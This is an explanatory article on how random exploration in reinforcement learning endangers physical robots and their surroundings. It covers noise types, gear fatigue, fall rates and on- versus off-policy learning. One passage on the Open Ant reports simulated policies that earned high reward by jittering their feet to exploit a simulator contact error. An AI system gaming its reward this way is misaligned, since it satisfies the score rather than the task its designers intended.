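# Safety of random exploration in machines that learn while operating in the physical world

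## Why a machine that learns on the job takes random actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. Some of the best-known successes of reinforcement learning came in games such as backgammon and Go, where the trials take place inside a computer and a bad move can at worst lose a game. When the controller drives a robot, a vehicle or an industrial plant, each trial moves real machinery and wears its parts. The controller must sometimes take actions that it does not rate as best, because otherwise errors in its ratings may never be corrected. Engineers call this exploration. Most algorithms explore by using a random number generator to pick the action or to alter the one the controller would otherwise have taken.

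### State, action, reward, policy and value

One example is a wheeled cart that carries bins across a warehouse and keeps adjusting its driving while it works. Its controller reads the sensors and issues a command thirty times a second. The readings (position, speed, distance to the nearest obstacle) describe the state. The command, say a speed and a steering angle, is the action. The controller receives a reward after each action, such as one point for every metre gained towards the packing tables and minus a hundred for a collision. The policy is the rule the controller uses to choose an action from what it observes.

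Control engineers have their own words for most of this. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review that tries to give the two fields a common vocabulary, speak of inputs where others speak of actions, and of a cost to minimise, which is the reward with its sign reversed. They describe the machine by an equation of this form:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t), w(t))

The next state is a function f of the present state s, the action a, and a disturbance w, such as a bump in the floor. But f also depends on how the weight is distributed in today's bin. The controller may have no data on that, so it cannot compute in advance what a steering command will do.

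The controller tries to learn the value of an action, which is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following the controller's policy.

Q(s, a) = expected value of r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The true values are unknown, so the controller uses estimates and corrects them after every step. In the simplest methods, the estimate for an action changes only when the controller takes that action. If the controller always takes the action with the highest estimate, it may never correct an estimate that is too low for a better action.

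### How a cart gets stuck on the worse route

Suppose the cart can reach the packing tables by two routes. Route A gets the bin there on time in 90% of trips and route B in 60%, but the controller knows neither figure, so it tries each route once. There is a 6% chance (0.1 × 0.6) that A fails and B succeeds. A greedy controller, which always takes the route with the best average so far, then chooses B. Later delays lower B's average but can never bring it to zero after one success, while A's average stays at zero because the controller never tries A again. The cart arrives late on 40% of its trips for as long as it runs, compared with 10% if it took route A.

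In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) start from an abstract version of this case and work out when greedy learning fails in general. (A bandit is a repeated choice among options with uncertain rewards.) Greedy learning fails only if there is what they call a decoy, a possible world that fits the learner's initial assumptions and in which the worse option is the best one but yields the same rewards as in reality. For the cart, the decoy is a warehouse where B succeeds 60% of the time and A only 30%. Always driving B produces the same data in the decoy as in the real warehouse, so the controller never discovers its error. If the greedy controller knew beforehand that the two success rates add up to 150%, it would infer A's 90% from B's 60% and recover.

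Where a decoy exists, they prove that a greedy learner that starts with one sample of each option has a positive, though possibly very small, probability of staying on the decoy for ever, so its expected loss grows in proportion to time. The proof covers problems with a finite set of possible reward functions, and they extend it to reinforcement learning that proceeds in episodes.

Over a limited period, exploration can lose more than it gains. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, keep the greedy rule but rate each option by (S + a)/(N + b), where S counts successes, N counts trials, and a and b are imaginary successes and trials added at the start. If both routes start with three imaginary trips, all on time, A scores 3/4 after its first failure and B scores 4/4 after its first success. The cart then takes B until B's score, falling towards its true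 60%, drops below 75%, when it tries A again without any random draw. In their numerical experiments, tuned versions of this rule matched or beat established exploration methods. A learner can therefore avoid getting stuck on a worse option without acting at random, but it needs some way of returning to options with a poor record. On a physical machine, trying such an option again can do damage whether or not the choice was random.

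Both analyses also assume that success rates stay fixed, but they can change as a machine wears. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.2 kg four-legged robot that learns to walk on a laboratory floor. As it learned, it gradually wore holes in its feet, and its steps ground fine dust off the fibreboard, which changed the friction underfoot. A gait that scored badly in the first hour may be the right one in the tenth, and a controller that has stopped exploring may miss the change. This is the main argument for letting a machine keep exploring after it enters service.

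### Two ways of adding chance

The textbook method for a controller with a finite menu of actions is epsilon-greedy choice. At each step:

- with probability ε, a(t) is a uniformly random draw from all available actions;
- with probability 1 − ε, a(t) is the action with the highest estimate Q(s(t), a).

The random draw can also select the best-rated action, so a controller with K available actions chooses a different one with probability ε(K − 1)/K, which is less than ε.

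In one set of hardware experiments, the Open Ant robot's controller chose one of eight leg movements every half second, picking at random with probability ε = 0.255. On average, about 2,450 of the 9,600 choices in an 80-minute trial would be random, and about 2,140 would differ from the best-rated movement. In each of five trials, the robot was walking at 2 to 4 cm/s after roughly an hour. Lupu and colleagues chose their settings by searching 100 configurations in simulation and keeping the one with the highest average reward. The reward measured only progress across the floor, so the selection did not account for damage to the robot, a risk they addressed in the design of its body.

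Speeds, angles and torques vary continuously, and there the usual method adds a random amount to the policy's output. With Gaussian action noise the command becomes

a(t) = π(s(t)) + σ·n(t)

where π(s(t)) is the action that the policy prescribes, n(t) is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution for each component of the action, and σ sets the size of the disturbance. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), on the further training of a controller for a robot arm and hand, adds a scaled random term of this kind to the controller's corrections. The disturbed command passes through safety clamps before execution, and the noise is off during evaluation. Other schemes make successive draws depend on one another so that the commands change more smoothly, as in *Fade to... Red?* (2026), a comparison run wholly in simulation.

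The two methods expose a machine to different risks. Under epsilon-greedy choice with ε = 0.05, the cart behaves normally on 95% of steps, but on any of the others it may take any available action, including steering at full lock at full speed. Gaussian noise disturbs every step, usually by a little. If σ is 0.1 m/s, about two thirds of the speed commands lie within 0.1 m/s of what the policy prescribes. The clamps are needed because the normal distribution has no upper limit. At thirty draws a second, a deviation of more than 0.3 m/s occurs about every 12 seconds, and one of more than 0.4 m/s about every 9 minutes.

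Neither formula contains a term for danger. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of accident risks in machine learning, makes this objection to epsilon-greedy choice and to methods that treat every untried action as promising until experience shows otherwise. It adds that exploration that follows a consistent plan over many steps could do more harm than single random actions, because a bad plan takes the machine further in the wrong direction. A little prior knowledge is often enough to tell which actions are dangerous, according to the survey, but random selection does not use that knowledge.

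### Where the learning takes place

How much a random action matters depends on where the machine takes it. In simulation, a crash wastes some computing time. On hardware being trained before use, in a laboratory or a fenced test area, the same action can break the machine, but staff are there to stop it, repair it and put it back at the start. A cart that keeps learning during use explores among shelves, goods and people while it does its job. Random exploration raises questions of physical safety in the second and third settings.

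Exploring in simulation can produce a competent starting policy, but it can also mislead an engineer about which policy will work best on the real machine. Simulated training is one of the standard ways to avoid real accidents, since, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a drone cannot crash freely thousands of times in the real world. In the Open Ant experiments, Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 policies in simulation, each for the equivalent of about 13 hours, and ran ten of them on the real robot for ten minutes each without further learning. All ten walked in the right direction, but their ranking changed, and the policy that came first in simulation came sixth on the real robot. In earlier attempts, some policies had earned high simulated rewards by jittering the feet very fast, which exploited an error in the simulated contact with the ground and did not move the real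 robot.

Even when a machine can train in simulation, it usually still has to do some exploring in the real world. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), which covers training robot hands with a person ready to intervene, finds that an accurate simulator reduces this need, but that the real robot must still adapt to a new hand or a new task. Each mistake it makes while exploring uses up robot time and someone's attention.

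Lupu and colleagues divide the settings differently, separating design time, before regular deployment, from run time, during it. They call their own hardware trials run-time learning because the robot learned in real time as it moved. But an experimenter paused the trials to free the robot when its legs caught in its cables, and nobody depended on the robot for anything, so for questions of safety those trials belong with learning before use. They also observe that most reinforcement-learning experiments never leave the laboratory. Direct evidence about the third setting is therefore thinner than evidence about the other two.

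### Harm to the machine, its surroundings and people

Damage to the machine is the best-documented harm, because it interrupts experiments. While developing the Open Ant, its builders saw worn foot tips, a fractured hip cover and cracked leg housings. A leg also broke off during a learning run, perhaps because a screw was missing, and they repaired it within ten minutes and carried on. Ordinary walking also causes wear, so random actions can't account for all of this damage. The builders did treat random actions as a hazard, though. A second learning algorithm begins with purely random movement, and they shortened that phase from 5,000 steps to 2,000 steps (about four minutes), partly because random actions might damage the robot. Average reward was about the same. They also limited the joints so that the legs could not strike each other, and fitted knee motors rated at 0.82 newton-metres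 where they estimated a need of 0.66. The motors of a cheaper version deliver 0.28 newton-metres against an estimated need of 0.54, and tend to overheat. The builders warn that more complex robots could require much more effort than fitting a larger motor.

A machine can also damage its surroundings. A robot helicopter that crashes may damage property, and a badly chosen command in an industrial control system may disrupt a whole process. In handling tasks, damage to the machine and damage to its surroundings are harder to separate. *OHP-RL* (2026), on robot arms that learn under human guidance, lists unstable contacts, stress on the hardware and irreversible failures among the results of unsafe exploration.

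A machine that shares space with people, as self-driving vehicles and service robots do, can harm them. Brunke and colleagues therefore ask for safety guarantees during learning as well as for the finished policy. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls occasional random actions effective in small environments with plenty of training time, but unsafe in the real world. Experience with small laboratory robots is little help in judging how severe such accidents could be. The Open Ant, walking at 4 cm/s, has about a thousandth of a joule of kinetic energy, while a loaded cart of 300 kg moving at 1.5 m/s has about 340 joules.

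### How often a rare danger comes up

Even a small ε produces many random actions, because controllers decide many times a second. At 30 steps a second with ε = 0.05, the cart takes 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 random actions a second, or 5,400 an hour. Suppose that one random action in 100,000 is dangerous, although no one has measured the rate for such a cart. The cart would then take a dangerous action about once every 18.5 hours on average. A fleet of 100 carts would take 540,000 random actions an hour, with a dangerous one about every 11 minutes.

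In general, the average time between dangerous actions is 1/(M·F·ε·q), where M is the number of machines, F the number of decisions per second and q the share of random actions that are dangerous. Cutting ε to a tenth makes the interval ten times longer, 185 hours for one cart and just under two hours for the fleet, but it also leaves the controller with a tenth of the random trials to learn from. If each of the 100 carts works 2,000 hours a year, the fleet takes about 1.1 billion random actions a year. To expect no more than one dangerous action a year, the operator would need q to be below roughly one in a billion, and no practical amount of road testing could confirm a rate that low beforehand.

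A constant q is a simplification, because the danger is concentrated in certain states and at certain hours of the day. A sudden swerve is harmless in an empty aisle but may injure a nearby person with a ladder. The danger also depends on how long each random action lasts. At 30 steps a second, a cart moving at 1.5 m/s travels 5 cm during one random command, and the wheels may hardly respond before the next command overrides it, whereas each random choice on the Open Ant lasted half a second. Even a dangerous action may not cause an accident, since the person may step aside or the brakes may hold. The average rate can therefore overstate the risk in one building and badly understate it in another with the same ε.

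## How exploration noise acts on motors, gears and balance

A random command that lasts a thirtieth of a second mostly shakes a machine, while one that lasts several seconds can move it across the room. Some exploration methods draw a new random number at every step, some make each draw resemble the last, and some draw once and keep the result for a whole episode (one attempt at the task, from start to reset). Two methods with noise of the same average size can therefore differ greatly in how fast they wear the gears and how often they make a robot fall.

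### The same amount of noise, spread differently over time

Suppose each command moves a robot's gripper a short distance, and exploration adds a random movement with a standard deviation of 1 cm. With white noise, where every draw is independent, successive random movements typically differ by √2 = 1.41 cm. Many of these movements cancel out, so after 50 steps the gripper is typically only √50 = 7.1 cm from where the policy alone would have put it.

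Now let each draw have a correlation ρ with the one before:

n(t) = ρ·n(t−1) + √(1 − ρ²)·g(t)

Here g(t) is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution, and the square root keeps the typical size of the noise at 1 cm. The noise typically changes by √(2(1 − ρ)) from one step to the next, which is 0.45 cm when ρ = 0.9. It now tends to push the same way for several steps. The variance of the displacement after N steps is N + 2·Σ(N − k)·ρ^k, where k runs from 1 to N − 1. After 50 steps the variance is 771 cm², so the typical displacement is about 28 cm.

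| | White noise | Correlation 0.9 | One draw kept for the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical change between successive commands | 1.41 cm | 0.45 cm | 0 |
| Jerk (mean squared second difference) | 6.0 cm² | 0.42 cm² | 0 |
| Changes of direction per second, at 30 commands a second | 15 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Typical displacement after 50 steps | 7.1 cm | 28 cm | 50 cm |

Smoother noise therefore moves the gripper further. If an engineer replaces white noise with correlated noise and leaves σ unchanged, the gearbox runs more quietly but the gripper drifts four times as far. Keeping the displacement at 7.1 cm would require cutting σ to about a quarter of its original value. This calculation assumes that the policy does not correct the drift. A policy that steers back towards a target will cancel some of it, and has more time to do so when the drift is slow.

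### White noise: a new draw at every step

Soft actor-critic (SAC), a learning algorithm in wide use in robotics, chooses its training actions by this formula:

a(t) = tanh(μ(s(t)) + σ(s(t))·n(t))

Most papers write ε_t for the random draw n(t). A neural network computes the mean μ and the noise size σ from the current state, and the function tanh squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1, which the software scales to the range of the motor. The noise therefore can't push a command outside the motor's range, but it can easily push one to either end. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, as in an untrained policy, about one command in seven exceeds 90% of full power in either direction, and the next command may drive the motor the opposite way.

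A real motor cannot fully follow commands that change randomly at every step. If it has a time constant of 0.1 seconds and receives 30 commands a second, it gets 28% of the way to each new command before the next one arrives. White noise of size σ then produces motion of size 0.41σ, which falls to 0.22σ at 100 commands a second. If successive noise values have a correlation of 0.9, the motion is 0.87σ at 30 commands a second. *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Raffin, Kober and Stulp, 2020) lists poor exploration, caused by successive disturbances cancelling out, among the drawbacks of white noise observed on three real robots. Raising σ would restore the movement, but it would also make the motor current swing harder.

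The duration of one step is also often unclear. Lupu and colleagues point out that common software interfaces for reinforcement learning, such as Gymnasium, leave out timing details that matter on a real machine. A simulated robot can wait while the computer works out the next action, but a real one keeps moving under the last command, so a slow calculation makes a brief random action last longer.

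Gears add a second problem because there is a little free play between their teeth, called backlash. When the torque reverses, the driving tooth crosses the gap and strikes the tooth on the other side. White noise centred on zero changes sign on half of all steps, and noise with a correlation of 0.9 does so on 14%. A steady load partly protects a joint. If the policy already applies a torque of three times σ, white noise reverses it on only 0.13% of steps, roughly once every 25 seconds. Joints that carry almost no load take the most strikes. If the noise is smaller than the gap, the motor can rattle back and forth inside it without moving the arm, which wears the gears and gives the learner no information.

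Resonance amplifies a steady vibration at a structure's natural frequency by a factor of about 1/(2ζ), where ζ is the structure's damping ratio. For a lightly damped part with ζ = 0.02, the factor is 25, so a shake of 1 mm becomes a sway of 25 mm. Random noise has a milder effect because it spreads its energy over many frequencies. If a warehouse cart carries a mast that sways at 5 Hz with the same damping, white noise at 30 commands a second would make the mast sway by about 3.5 times the size of the noise. Noise with a correlation of 0.9 would reduce that to about 1.6 times. But the correlated noise excites a load that swings at 0.3 Hz 3.7 times as strongly as white noise of the same size. Correlated noise can therefore be the worse choice for a crane or a tank of liquid, and an engineer needs to know the machine's natural frequencies before choosing.

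Some robots rely on resonance to move. The small quadruped bert, which Raffin (2025) describes in *Enabling Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, has soft springs between its motors and its legs. Its cheap motors have a gear ratio of 1:325 and cannot move it well by force alone, so it has to store energy in the springs and release it at the right moment. Raffin compares driving the robot against its natural rhythm to pushing a child's swing at the wrong frequency. White noise puts little of its energy at any one frequency, so most of the shaking is probably wasted on a machine like this.

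The effect of noise on balance depends on how much spare capacity the controller has to correct for it. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trained a simulated two-legged runner with a recovery policy to rescue it from dangerous states, then repeated the training with white noise added to every action, including the recovery policy's. Over ten runs, the mean number of falls was 164 without added noise, 182 with σ = 0.05 and 388 with σ = 0.10. The spread between runs was large (standard deviations of 211, 267 and 329), so the first increase is not evidence of an effect and the second is only weak evidence. At σ = 0.20 the mean rose to 1,659 falls, and the reward dropped from 4,609 to 1,863. *SafeExplorer* attributes this to the noise having become about as large as the recovery policy's own corrections.

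White noise can also damage a machine that stays well within its limits. Raffin and his colleagues tried it on David, a humanoid robot at the German Aerospace Center whose flexible neck moves when four motors pull on tendons. The controller changed the tendon forces 30 times a second, by at most 5 newtons, and a safety limit kept each force between 10 and 40 newtons. The limit didn't restrict how often the forces changed, and the team had to stop early because the rapid changes rubbed the tendons against their bearings and would have broken them.

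### Noise that persists for many steps

The oldest remedy in common use is the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a pull back towards the centre:

n(t) = n(t−1) − κ·n(t−1) + η·g(t)

The pull κ sets how long past noise affects later noise, and η sets the size of each new disturbance. In the bachelor's thesis *Correlated Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hensel (2019) shows that the process is white noise when κ = 1 and wanders without bound when κ = 0. In his samples, noise with κ above about 0.4 behaved much like white noise. The gripper example with ρ = 0.9 corresponds to κ = 0.1.

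Coloured noise has power proportional to 1/f^β, where f is frequency and β sets how strongly successive draws are correlated. To produce it, a program draws random strengths for a range of frequencies, multiplies each by f^(−β/2), converts the result into a sequence over time and rescales it to a standard deviation of 1. White, pink and red noise therefore have the same distribution at any single moment and differ only in how each draw relates to the ones before it. A larger β gives more weight to slow swings and less to quick ones.

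An engineer can also draw a few random commands and join them with a smooth curve. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026) describes doing this on a real robot driven by air-filled artificial muscles. The researchers drew a random command every half second, connected the commands with a cubic spline and ran each movement for two seconds. They also added a little white noise, with a standard deviation of at most 0.003 on a scale from −1 to 1. Such slow commands can carry a limb a long way, so the researchers capped the air pressure to keep the joints from reaching their limits even at full command. They were collecting data for a model of the muscles, so no policy corrected the movement.

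### Gear wear against falls: the Leo study

*Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning* (Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues, 2017) shows what can go wrong when engineers protect only one part of a robot. The study compared nine ways of choosing actions on a model of Leo, a two-legged walking robot. Earlier work had put the life of Leo's gearboxes at about five minutes when the robot learned to walk from scratch. The researchers used only simulation because tests on the real robot would have kept damaging it.

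Leo's controller chose among seven voltages for each motor, from −10.7 to 10.7 volts, about 30 times a second. The researchers estimated gear fatigue with a formula that adds a little damage at every reversal of torque:

J = Σ 1/(45·N)

N is the number of full reversals that the gear would survive at that torque, and the 45 teeth of the last gear share the load. The gear has failed when J reaches 1, so the final value of J is roughly the number of gear replacements the training would have needed. Each run covered about eight hours of simulated time, and the figures below are averages over 50 runs.

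| How Leo chose actions | Fatigue while learning | Falls | Return (total reward) | Gear life under the final policy, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (no random actions) | 69 | 1,984 | 1,908 | 13 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.05 | 79 | 3,529 | 2,109 | 12 |
| Epsilon-greedy, random actions close to the previous one (ε-PADA) | 55 | 2,478 | 2,193 | 18 |
| Every action close to the previous one (PADA) | 1.9 | 5,099 | 1,824 | 699 |
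| PADA with a wider limit (PADA-2) | 4.9 | 2,962 | 1,930 | 166 |
| Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise | 58 | 15,919 | 3,501 | 54 |
| Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise plus PADA | 2.9 | 12,435 | 2,811 | 1,292 |

Under PADA ("previous action-dependent action"), the controller can either keep its voltage at each step or move to a neighbouring one, 3.57 volts away. This cut the estimated fatigue by a factor of about 40 compared with epsilon-greedy choice, but the robot fell 44% more often. Koryakovskiy and colleagues suggest that a robot sometimes has to reverse a motor at once to stay upright, which PADA prevents. The voltage limit supports this explanation, because going from full power in one direction to full power in the other takes six steps, or 0.2 seconds. A body with its weight half a metre above its feet behaves like an upside-down pendulum, and in 0.2 seconds any lean grows by a factor of about 2.4.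 PADA-2 allows larger voltage changes, which halves the delay, and falls dropped to 2,962.

So no method minimised both gear fatigue and falls, because the quick reversals that wear the gears also help to prevent falls. But some methods were useful compromises. PADA-2 caused less fatigue and fewer falls than epsilon-greedy choice, with a slightly lower return. Epsilon-greedy with correlated random actions, which the table leaves out, had 41% fewer falls than the ordinary version, and the differences in fatigue and return were too small to show which version was better.

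Random actions account for little of the gear wear. The greedy controller took none, and its fatigue was 69, compared with 79 when random actions were included, a difference well within the uncertainty. Limiting only the random actions reduced fatigue to 55, whereas limiting every action reduced it to 1.9. Most of the reversals evidently came from the learner's own choices, as the voltage it rated highest flipped from one step to the next. This pattern continued when the researchers tested the trained policies without random actions. A gearbox would have lasted 12 minutes under the policy from epsilon-greedy training and more than 11 hours under the one from PADA, where the limit still applied.

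Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise earned the highest return by far but caused about one fall every two seconds. Its settings explain much of this. The researchers used κ = 0.001, which gives a correlation of 0.999 between steps and a memory of about 33 seconds. Over a long enough run, the noise reaches a typical size of 4.8 volts, nearly half the motor's maximum. Leo was in effect trying to walk with a large, almost constant error in each motor. The researchers chose these settings for the highest return, but took the settings for epsilon-greedy and PADA from earlier work. Milder noise might have caused far fewer falls.

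The fatigue formula also ignores damage from falls and the impact of the feet. Policies from Ornstein-Uhlenbeck training lifted the legs higher, and the swinging leg was moving at 0.87 m/s just before the heel struck the ground, compared with 0.66 m/s after epsilon-greedy training. At equal mass, that is about 74% more kinetic energy per step. The researchers favoured PADA and its variants for Leo because its last gear is aluminium and wears quickly, but they thought a robot with hardened steel gears that can survive a fall might do better with Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise.

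### Coloured noise in 6,000 simulated runs

The largest comparison of noise colours on robot tasks is the more recent *Fade to... Red?*, in which Francisco López and Francisco Cruz trained SAC on four simulated tasks. In three of them a robot arm reaches a point, pushes a block, or picks up a block and places it. In the fourth a robot hand turns a block in its palm. They tested seven noise colours from white to red, both fixed and changing over time, plus a method called gSDE that makes the noise a function of the state. They ran each of the resulting 50 strategies from 30 random starts per task, for a total of 6,000 runs.

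A schedule starts at one colour and ends at another. Training divides into K = 20 equal blocks, and in block k (counting from 0) the colour is

β = β_start + (β_end − β_start)·k/(K − 1)

They first moved the arm with noise alone, without a trained policy, for episodes of 50 steps. The gripper's maximum distance from its start averaged 24.5 cm with white noise, 47.0 cm with pink and 61.4 cm with red, while jerk fell from 2.35 with white noise to 0.12 with red. This full simulation of an arm shows the same pattern as the gripper example. Jerk fell less during training, averaging 0.53 of the white-noise level with pink noise, 0.32 with red and 0.44 with gSDE, probably because the policy's own commands also cause jerk, which changing the noise doesn't remove.

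No strategy did significantly better than white noise by the end of training. Many coloured strategies learned faster on average, but most of the gain came from reaching, the easiest task. The mean success rate over training on that task was 0.55 with white noise, 0.67 with pink and 0.66 with red. On picking and placing, 15 of the 48 coloured strategies learned significantly more slowly. López and Cruz suggest that slowly changing noise may hold the gripper open or closed for long stretches, so it seldom grasps anything by chance.

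The noise colour at the end of training made no significant difference to learning, but ending with red noise cut jerk to 49–60% of its level with white noise, depending on the task. SAC reduces σ as it learns, so by then the noise has little influence on what the policy discovers, though it still shakes the robot. An engineer could switch to smoother noise late in training with almost no effect on learning, at least on tasks like these.

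The researchers recommend red noise for this kind of robot learning, where earlier work had recommended pink. The evidence on physical safety is weaker than the number of runs suggests. The researchers calculated jerk from the commands, which a real arm would alter through its own lag, backlash and resonance. The jerk score also doesn't measure where the arm goes. Strongly correlated noise can push a robot into the edges of its workspace, and a gripper that wanders 61 cm may reach a table, a wall or a person. Red noise also did well partly because the episodes were short and the researchers cut off its slowest swings, which kept it from becoming a constant push for the whole episode. They think pink noise may still be better for longer tasks.

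### Noise that lasts for a whole episode

With parameter noise, the algorithm alters the policy instead of the action. It adds a random number to each of the policy's internal parameters w at the start of an episode and then follows the altered policy until the end:

a(t) = π(s(t); w + d), with d drawn once per episode

With parameter noise, the robot's behaviour is consistent, since the same state always leads to the same action, but it can be consistently wrong. Hensel compared parameter noise with white noise on a simulated pendulum, using a policy that already knew how to swing it up and hold it there. With white noise, all 100 trial runs stayed close to the normal path, even at the highest level he plotted. With parameter noise of 0.09 or more, the pendulum spun right round in some runs, and did so more often as the noise grew. He suggests that the runs with white noise stayed steady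 because its disturbances cancel out and because the policy, having trained with the same kind of noise, had learned to correct for them. Parameter noise reached a wider range of states, but by his entropy estimates the states it visited were not more varied overall.

State-dependent exploration leaves the policy as it is and adds a random function of the state to its output. Raffin and his co-authors developed the generalised version, gSDE:

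a(t) = μ(s(t)) + D·z(s(t))

D is a table of random numbers, and z(s) is the output of the policy network's last internal layer. The disturbance changes smoothly as long as the state does. The algorithm redraws D every n steps. Setting n to 1 amounts to drawing new noise at each step, and setting it to the length of an episode means redrawing D once per episode, as in the original method.

For a simple linear policy, state-dependent noise and parameter noise are the same thing. Both change how strongly the controller reacts to an error, which can be dangerous for a machine that has to balance. Suppose a robot needs a correction of at least 8 units for each unit of lean, and its policy supplies 10. If the noise in this correction has a standard deviation of 2, the correction will be too weak in about 16% of episodes, and the robot will fall in those episodes even if its movements are smooth.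 White noise would disturb the robot but leave the correction at full strength.

A learner can also explore by drawing a whole model of the machine at random. It keeps a probability distribution over possible models, called a posterior, and updates it with data. At the start of each episode it draws one model and follows the best policy for that model until the episode ends. Hensel expects such methods to behave much like parameter noise in the short term, though he calls this a crude approximation. One difference is that the posterior narrows as data come in, so the learner's choices become less random where it has evidence. Until then, a cart that draws a model that overestimates the floor's grip will take corners too fast for the whole trip.

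### Why gSDE did badly in one study and well on real robots

gSDE came last in the comparison by López and Cruz. On average its learning efficiency was 0.75 standard deviations below that of white noise, and its final performance was 0.52 below. On real robots it succeeded where white noise had failed. After stopping the white-noise test on David's neck, Raffin and colleagues trained a controller with gSDE for two hours. On a test movement its average error was 2.65 mm in position and 2.85 degrees in orientation, compared with 1.32 mm and 2.90 degrees for a controller built by hand from a model of the neck. They also taught bert to walk in about eight hours of practice spread over several days, and a small radio-controlled car to drive round a track in under half an hour.

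How often the algorithm redraws its noise may be part of the explanation. López and Cruz redrew it once per episode, and earlier simulations had shown that the interval between redraws matters. Raffin reports results for a one-legged hopping robot over ten runs of a million steps. The table's continuity cost is 0 when the command never changes and 100 when it jumps across its full range at every step.

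| Noise redrawn | Return after training | Continuity cost while training |
|---|---|---|
| Every step (white noise) | 2,434 | 3.6 |
| Every 2 steps | 2,532 | 2.8 |
| Every 4 steps | 2,541 | 2.6 |
| Every 8 steps | 2,646 | 2.4 |
| Every 64 steps | 2,476 | 2.0 |
| Once per episode | 2,503 | 1.8 |
| No added noise | 1,661 | 1.8 |

Keeping the same noise for two steps removed nearly half of the extra roughness white noise had caused, with no loss of return. Redrawing the noise once per episode added no measurable roughness. Most differences in return between the intervals are within the uncertainty, but on a four-legged robot the return was 3,459 when the algorithm redrew every eight steps and 3,044 when it redrew once per episode. The redraw interval is probably not the whole explanation, because even redrawing once per episode worked reasonably well in these tests.

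The tasks and settings differed as well. López and Cruz used sparse rewards, which depend only on whether the robot has reached the goal, and they set some of the training parameters in trial runs with white noise. David's reward depended at every step on its distance from the target. The hardware experiments also had a different aim, which was to find out whether a robot could finish training without breaking. White noise never completed a run on David, so there is no final score to compare with gSDE's. The two sets of results are compatible, because gSDE may learn more slowly than white noise in simulation and still be the better choice for a robot that white noise would break.

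As an alternative to gSDE, Raffin and his co-authors trained the neck with ordinary SAC and a filter that removed command changes faster than about 2 Hz. The resulting controller was about as accurate as the gSDE one but almost twice as jittery on the test movement (0.38 against 0.20 on their measure).

### What the hardware evidence covers

Raffin lists wear from exploration among the challenges of learning on real robots, but he measures it by the continuity cost, which is calculated from the commands. The Leo study calculated fatigue from simulated torques. Engineers have seen damage on real machines, such as David's tendons and the holes in the Open Ant's feet, but they saw it during other work and did not compare types of noise under equal conditions. Lupu and colleagues fitted oversized motors, which help a robot survive random exploration but don't show how much wear a given type of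 noise causes. None of these studies includes a direct test, which would run identical gearboxes under white, pink and red noise of the same size and measure the free play in the gears at intervals.

Such a test would also have to allow for changes in the machine. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) uses simulations of worn arms to test controllers that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. The simulations represent wear as increased friction, backlash and give in the joints. Because real wear is uneven, they vary whether it affects every joint, only the three nearest the shoulder or only the elbow. A setting of σ that suited a new arm may therefore be wrong for the same arm a year later. In a worn elbow, more of each small random movement is taken up by the gap between the gear teeth. If the engineer raises σ to make the elbow move again,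 the teeth strike harder, and the less worn joints get more noise than they need.

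## What the learned policy does when the noise is switched off

Engineers often train a controller with exploration noise and remove the noise before the machine is deployed. The remaining policy may perform better than it did in training, or it may fail in ways that never appeared in training. The outcome depends largely on what the learning algorithm assumed about later actions when it estimated the value of each action. An on-policy algorithm assumes that the controller will keep exploring as it does now, so its estimates include the harm from later random mistakes. An off-policy algorithm learns about one policy while the controller follows another. In the best-known case, it values each action as if every later action will be the one with the highest estimated value.

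### SARSA, Q-learning and the cliff

The standard on-policy algorithm, SARSA, and the standard off-policy one, Q-learning, differ in a single term:

SARSA: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

Here α scales each correction, r is the reward for action a, and s′ is the state that follows. SARSA uses the value of a′, the action the controller takes next, which may be random. Q-learning uses the highest action value in s′, whichever action the controller takes next.

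A textbook example called cliff walking shows the effect. A simulated machine crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and the ten cells between those corners are a cliff. The machine loses 1 point for each move and 100 for a fall, which also returns it to the start. The shortest path runs along the edge and takes 13 moves. With ε = 0.1 and four possible moves, the machine has a 0.1/4 = 2.5% chance of stepping off the edge from each of the ten cells beside the cliff. It passes all ten with probability 0.975^10 = 0.776, so it falls on about 22% of crossings.

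Suppose the next cell on the edge is ten moves from the goal. Without noise, the best move there is worth −10, moving up or left −12, and stepping over −113 (the fall plus 13 moves from the start). Q-learning uses −10. SARSA uses the value of whichever move comes next, which averages 0.925 × (−10) + 0.05 × (−12) + 0.025 × (−113) = −12.7. This difference builds up over ten cells, so SARSA learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid. Even one row further back, a fall requires two consecutive random steps down, which happens on about 0.6% of crossings. Q-learning learns the edge path, which is best only without noise, and earns less than SARSA during training because it keeps falling.

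SARSA is only as cautious as the engineer's penalty for falling makes it. Moving one row back from the edge adds two moves to each crossing. When ε is below about 0.8%, those two moves reduce the total reward more than the falls they prevent would. The edge path is then better even for a machine that is still exploring, although that machine can fall on nearly 2% of crossings. If a fall means a cart going off a loading dock, a penalty equal to a hundred moves is far too small.

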